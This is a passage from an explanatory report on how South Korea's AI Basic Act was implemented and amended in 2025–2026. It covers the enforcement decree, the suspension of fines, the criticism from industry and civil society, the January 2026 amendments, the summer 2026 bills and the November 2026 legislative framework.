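In April, Hwang Jung-a, who like Cho represents Daejeon, introduced a bill to postpone Articles 31 to 35 until January 2029. These articles contain the rules on labelling, the safety duties for very large systems and all the duties on high-impact AI. Hwang argued that premature regulation could make Korea miss its chance to become an AI power, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). It is unclear whether Cho co-signed the bill, because the co-signers' names have not been found. His own 2024 bill had stressed safety, but that does not show what he thought about the timing.

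After the June election, Hwang said the Assembly was unlikely to review the bill soon because the new government had not settled its AI policy (Yoo, 2025, *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*). Cho became spokesperson for the National Policy Planning Committee, which prepared the new government's programme, but there is no known remark by him on the postponement.

On 24 December MSIT confirmed that the duties would start on time. But it promised to enforce them flexibly, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

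### What the enforcement decree settled

MSIT published a first draft of the enforcement decree in September 2025 and opened the formal comment period on 12 November. The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* (2025) reports that the ministry said it had taken account of the views of industry, civic groups and experts. Comments closed on 22 December, and two days later MSIT announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. The formal consultation therefore probably changed little, and critics probably had a better chance of influencing the text earlier in the autumn.

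The decree set the threshold that the Act had left open for very large systems. The extra safety duties apply to AI trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers), according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* (2026), citing the Korea Herald, reported that only a few of the most advanced systems were expected to reach it. A recruitment program could do serious harm with far less computing power, so the high-impact category matters more for most companies.

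The high-impact AI category remained the hardest part of the law to apply. No account found so far gives the decree's exact test for it. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer who advises companies on technology, recommended a closer check wherever AI makes or heavily influences decisions about people in lending, insurance, hiring or medicine.

Lee also explained who has duties under the Act. A shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model counts as an AI business, but a company does not become one just because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

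For generative AI, the rules allow labels that people can perceive or that only a machine can read. Companies do not have to give notice when the use of AI is already obvious.

### The suspension of fines

When MSIT published the draft decree, it announced a grace period of at least one year on fines. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that MSIT will generally defer both fines and investigations, except in rare cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The grace period would end in January 2027 at the earliest.

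Deferring investigations matters more than deferring fines, because most fines require an investigation first. It also eases a concern raised at the February hearing that competitors could trigger investigations with false reports.

Industry therefore got part of what Hwang's bill had offered, but unlike under that bill, companies already have the legal duties. Someone who sues a company over a harmful decision might be able to cite those duties, although it is unclear how a Korean court would treat a breach that MSIT had chosen not to pursue.

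### Objections from industry and on behalf of the public

Industry's most persistent complaint has been that the Act is vague. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, raised this problem at the February hearing and again shortly before the Act took effect. "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation," he told Financial News for *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objected that the Act's definition mixes AI that has a large effect with AI that is dangerous. A system that approves loans accurately, for example, has a large effect on people's lives but is not necessarily dangerous.

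The CCIA (2025), an American technology industry association, raised the related objection that the term "AI business" covered both companies that build AI and companies that add it to their own services. It wanted the decree to separate their duties. The Act defines the two groups separately, but the distinction has little effect if an article gives the same duty to "AI businesses" in general.

Other critics focused on the burden of compliance. DigiconAsia reported warnings that small companies might suspend their services or move to Japan, where the rules are voluntary. No count of companies that actually left has been found. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, praised the Act's support for industry. But they argued that the computing threshold, labels and high-impact designation would create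 paperwork without making companies more accountable.

MSIT responded with the grace period, a help desk and guidelines on each of the main duties. This is reasonable on cost, since companies have time to learn the rules before they risk a fine. It is less convincing on vagueness, because Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) still listed the criteria for high-impact AI among industry's concerns six months after the Act took effect.

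People affected by AI have gained less from the way the government has applied the Act. In 2024, civil society groups had asked for stronger penalties and clear protection for people who are subject to AI decisions but don't operate the systems themselves. The decree could not add either, because penalties and new rights require an act of the Assembly. The grace period then suspended most enforcement of the existing duties. An AI system's unfair rejection of a job applicant might fall under the exception for human rights violations, but an ordinary dispute about a missing explanation probably would not.

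Yang Seung-yeop found a similar imbalance in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), an article on the Act and social security. He concluded that the Act combines the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, but favours industry. He also wrote that it contains nothing specific on social security, whereas the EU's law at least gives governments a starting point.

MSIT's reply to these concerns is harder to find. The ministry said it had consulted civic groups on the decree, and it kept the duties despite pressure to suspend them. No direct answer from this period to the demand for stronger penalties was found.

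### The amendments of January 2026

The Assembly passed amendments to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect, and the government promulgated them on 20 January 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Some took effect with the Act on 22 January, and the parts that needed detailed rules took effect on 21 July.

Most of the changes promote the industry. Digital Today reports that public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. Officials who buy such products do not have to compensate their institution for any resulting loss unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This removes a reason for cautious officials to avoid new products, but it also weakens their incentive to check them carefully.

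The amendments also allow a public fund through which ordinary people can invest in AI start-ups, and give the state a legal basis for setting up AI research institutes. The national AI plan must cover the release of public data for training AI. The National AI Committee became the National AI Strategy Committee, with stronger powers to decide policy.

Some of the changes concern people who have difficulty using AI, such as older and disabled people. The government must consider their views when making AI policy and may help people on low incomes pay for AI services. The amended decree extends this group to job seekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region.

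This help with access to AI would let an unemployed person get support to pay for a chatbot, but it gives no new remedy to someone rejected by a recruitment program. The official list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows three new articles, all in the chapter on developing technology and industry rather than the chapter on ethics and trust, which contains the duties on companies.

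### The bills of summer 2026

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that members introduced nine more bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. By 7 August, seven were before the Science and ICT Committee and two were still in their public notice period. The article names the lead sponsors of seven of the nine bills.

| Introduced | Lead sponsor | Party | Aim |
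|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Kim Hyun | Democratic | Make companies limit in advance what AI agents may do |
| 26 June | Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | State that AI developers may use training data that is not personal information |
| 8 July | Kim Woo-young | Democratic | Exempt simple edits from AI labelling |
| 21 July | Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Require security checks before public bodies use AI |
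| July | Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Divide labelling duties between developers and service providers |
| 3 August | Kim Sung-won | People Power | Let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety |
| Summer | Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Treat AI that manages workers as high-impact |

Cho is not among these lead sponsors. He may have co-signed one or more of the bills, but the article gives only the number of signatories for most of them.

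Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable. Edaily's *유해 AI로부터 아이들 지킨다”…조인철 의원, ‘우리아이 AI 안심 패키지법’ 발의* (2026) reports that Jo In-cheol, a Gwangju member, announced a child-safety package on 23 June. The bill may be part of that package.

The two labelling bills would make the existing rules more precise. Kim Woo-young's bill would exempt a photographer who uses AI only to correct colours from labelling the picture. The exemption would also cover edits that do not substantially change the material or its meaning, as The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation* (2026) reports. That test could cause disputes, because a small change to a news photograph can alter its meaning. Ahn's bill would require developers to add a machine-readable mark and service providers to add one that users can recognise. Each kind of company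 would then have its own duty, much as the CCIA had wanted for the Act in general.

Jeon's bill responds most directly to the concern about people affected by AI. Hiring is already a high-impact field, and the bill would extend that category to AI systems that strongly influence how employers assign tasks or manage staff.

Kim Sung-won's bill would let the state designate a powerful model because of the danger it poses, even if its developer had trained it with relatively little computing power. Companies would find such a rule harder to predict than the fixed computing threshold.

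Members had also returned to the copyright question that the Act left open. Kim Ki-hyun introduced an amendment on copyright protection in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to the Basic Act on the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. Lee Hoon-ki's later bill would make it easier to use data for training, but it is unclear how the bill would apply to copyrighted books.

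### The framework of November 2026

By autumn the government was trying to bring order to a growing number of AI bills. Members and the government had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in the first 29 months of the 22nd Assembly, compared with 170 in all of the 21st (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Many of these bills covered AI in specific fields such as medicine or education, so separate committees could easily have written contradictory rules.

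The National AI Strategy Committee adopted a legislative framework on 6 November to prevent this. Under it, ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law, and propose a new one only if that is not enough. The main exception is defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, so the government plans separate legislation for them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

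The framework also calls for predictable rules for businesses and an immediate response when AI causes harm. These aims can conflict, since a quick response may mean a new rule that companies had no time to prepare for. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the framework would guide ministries when they write or amend the laws they administer, as ETNews reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (2026).

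It cannot stop Assembly members from proposing whatever they like, and it does not rule out new statutes, such as the planned National Data Framework Act.
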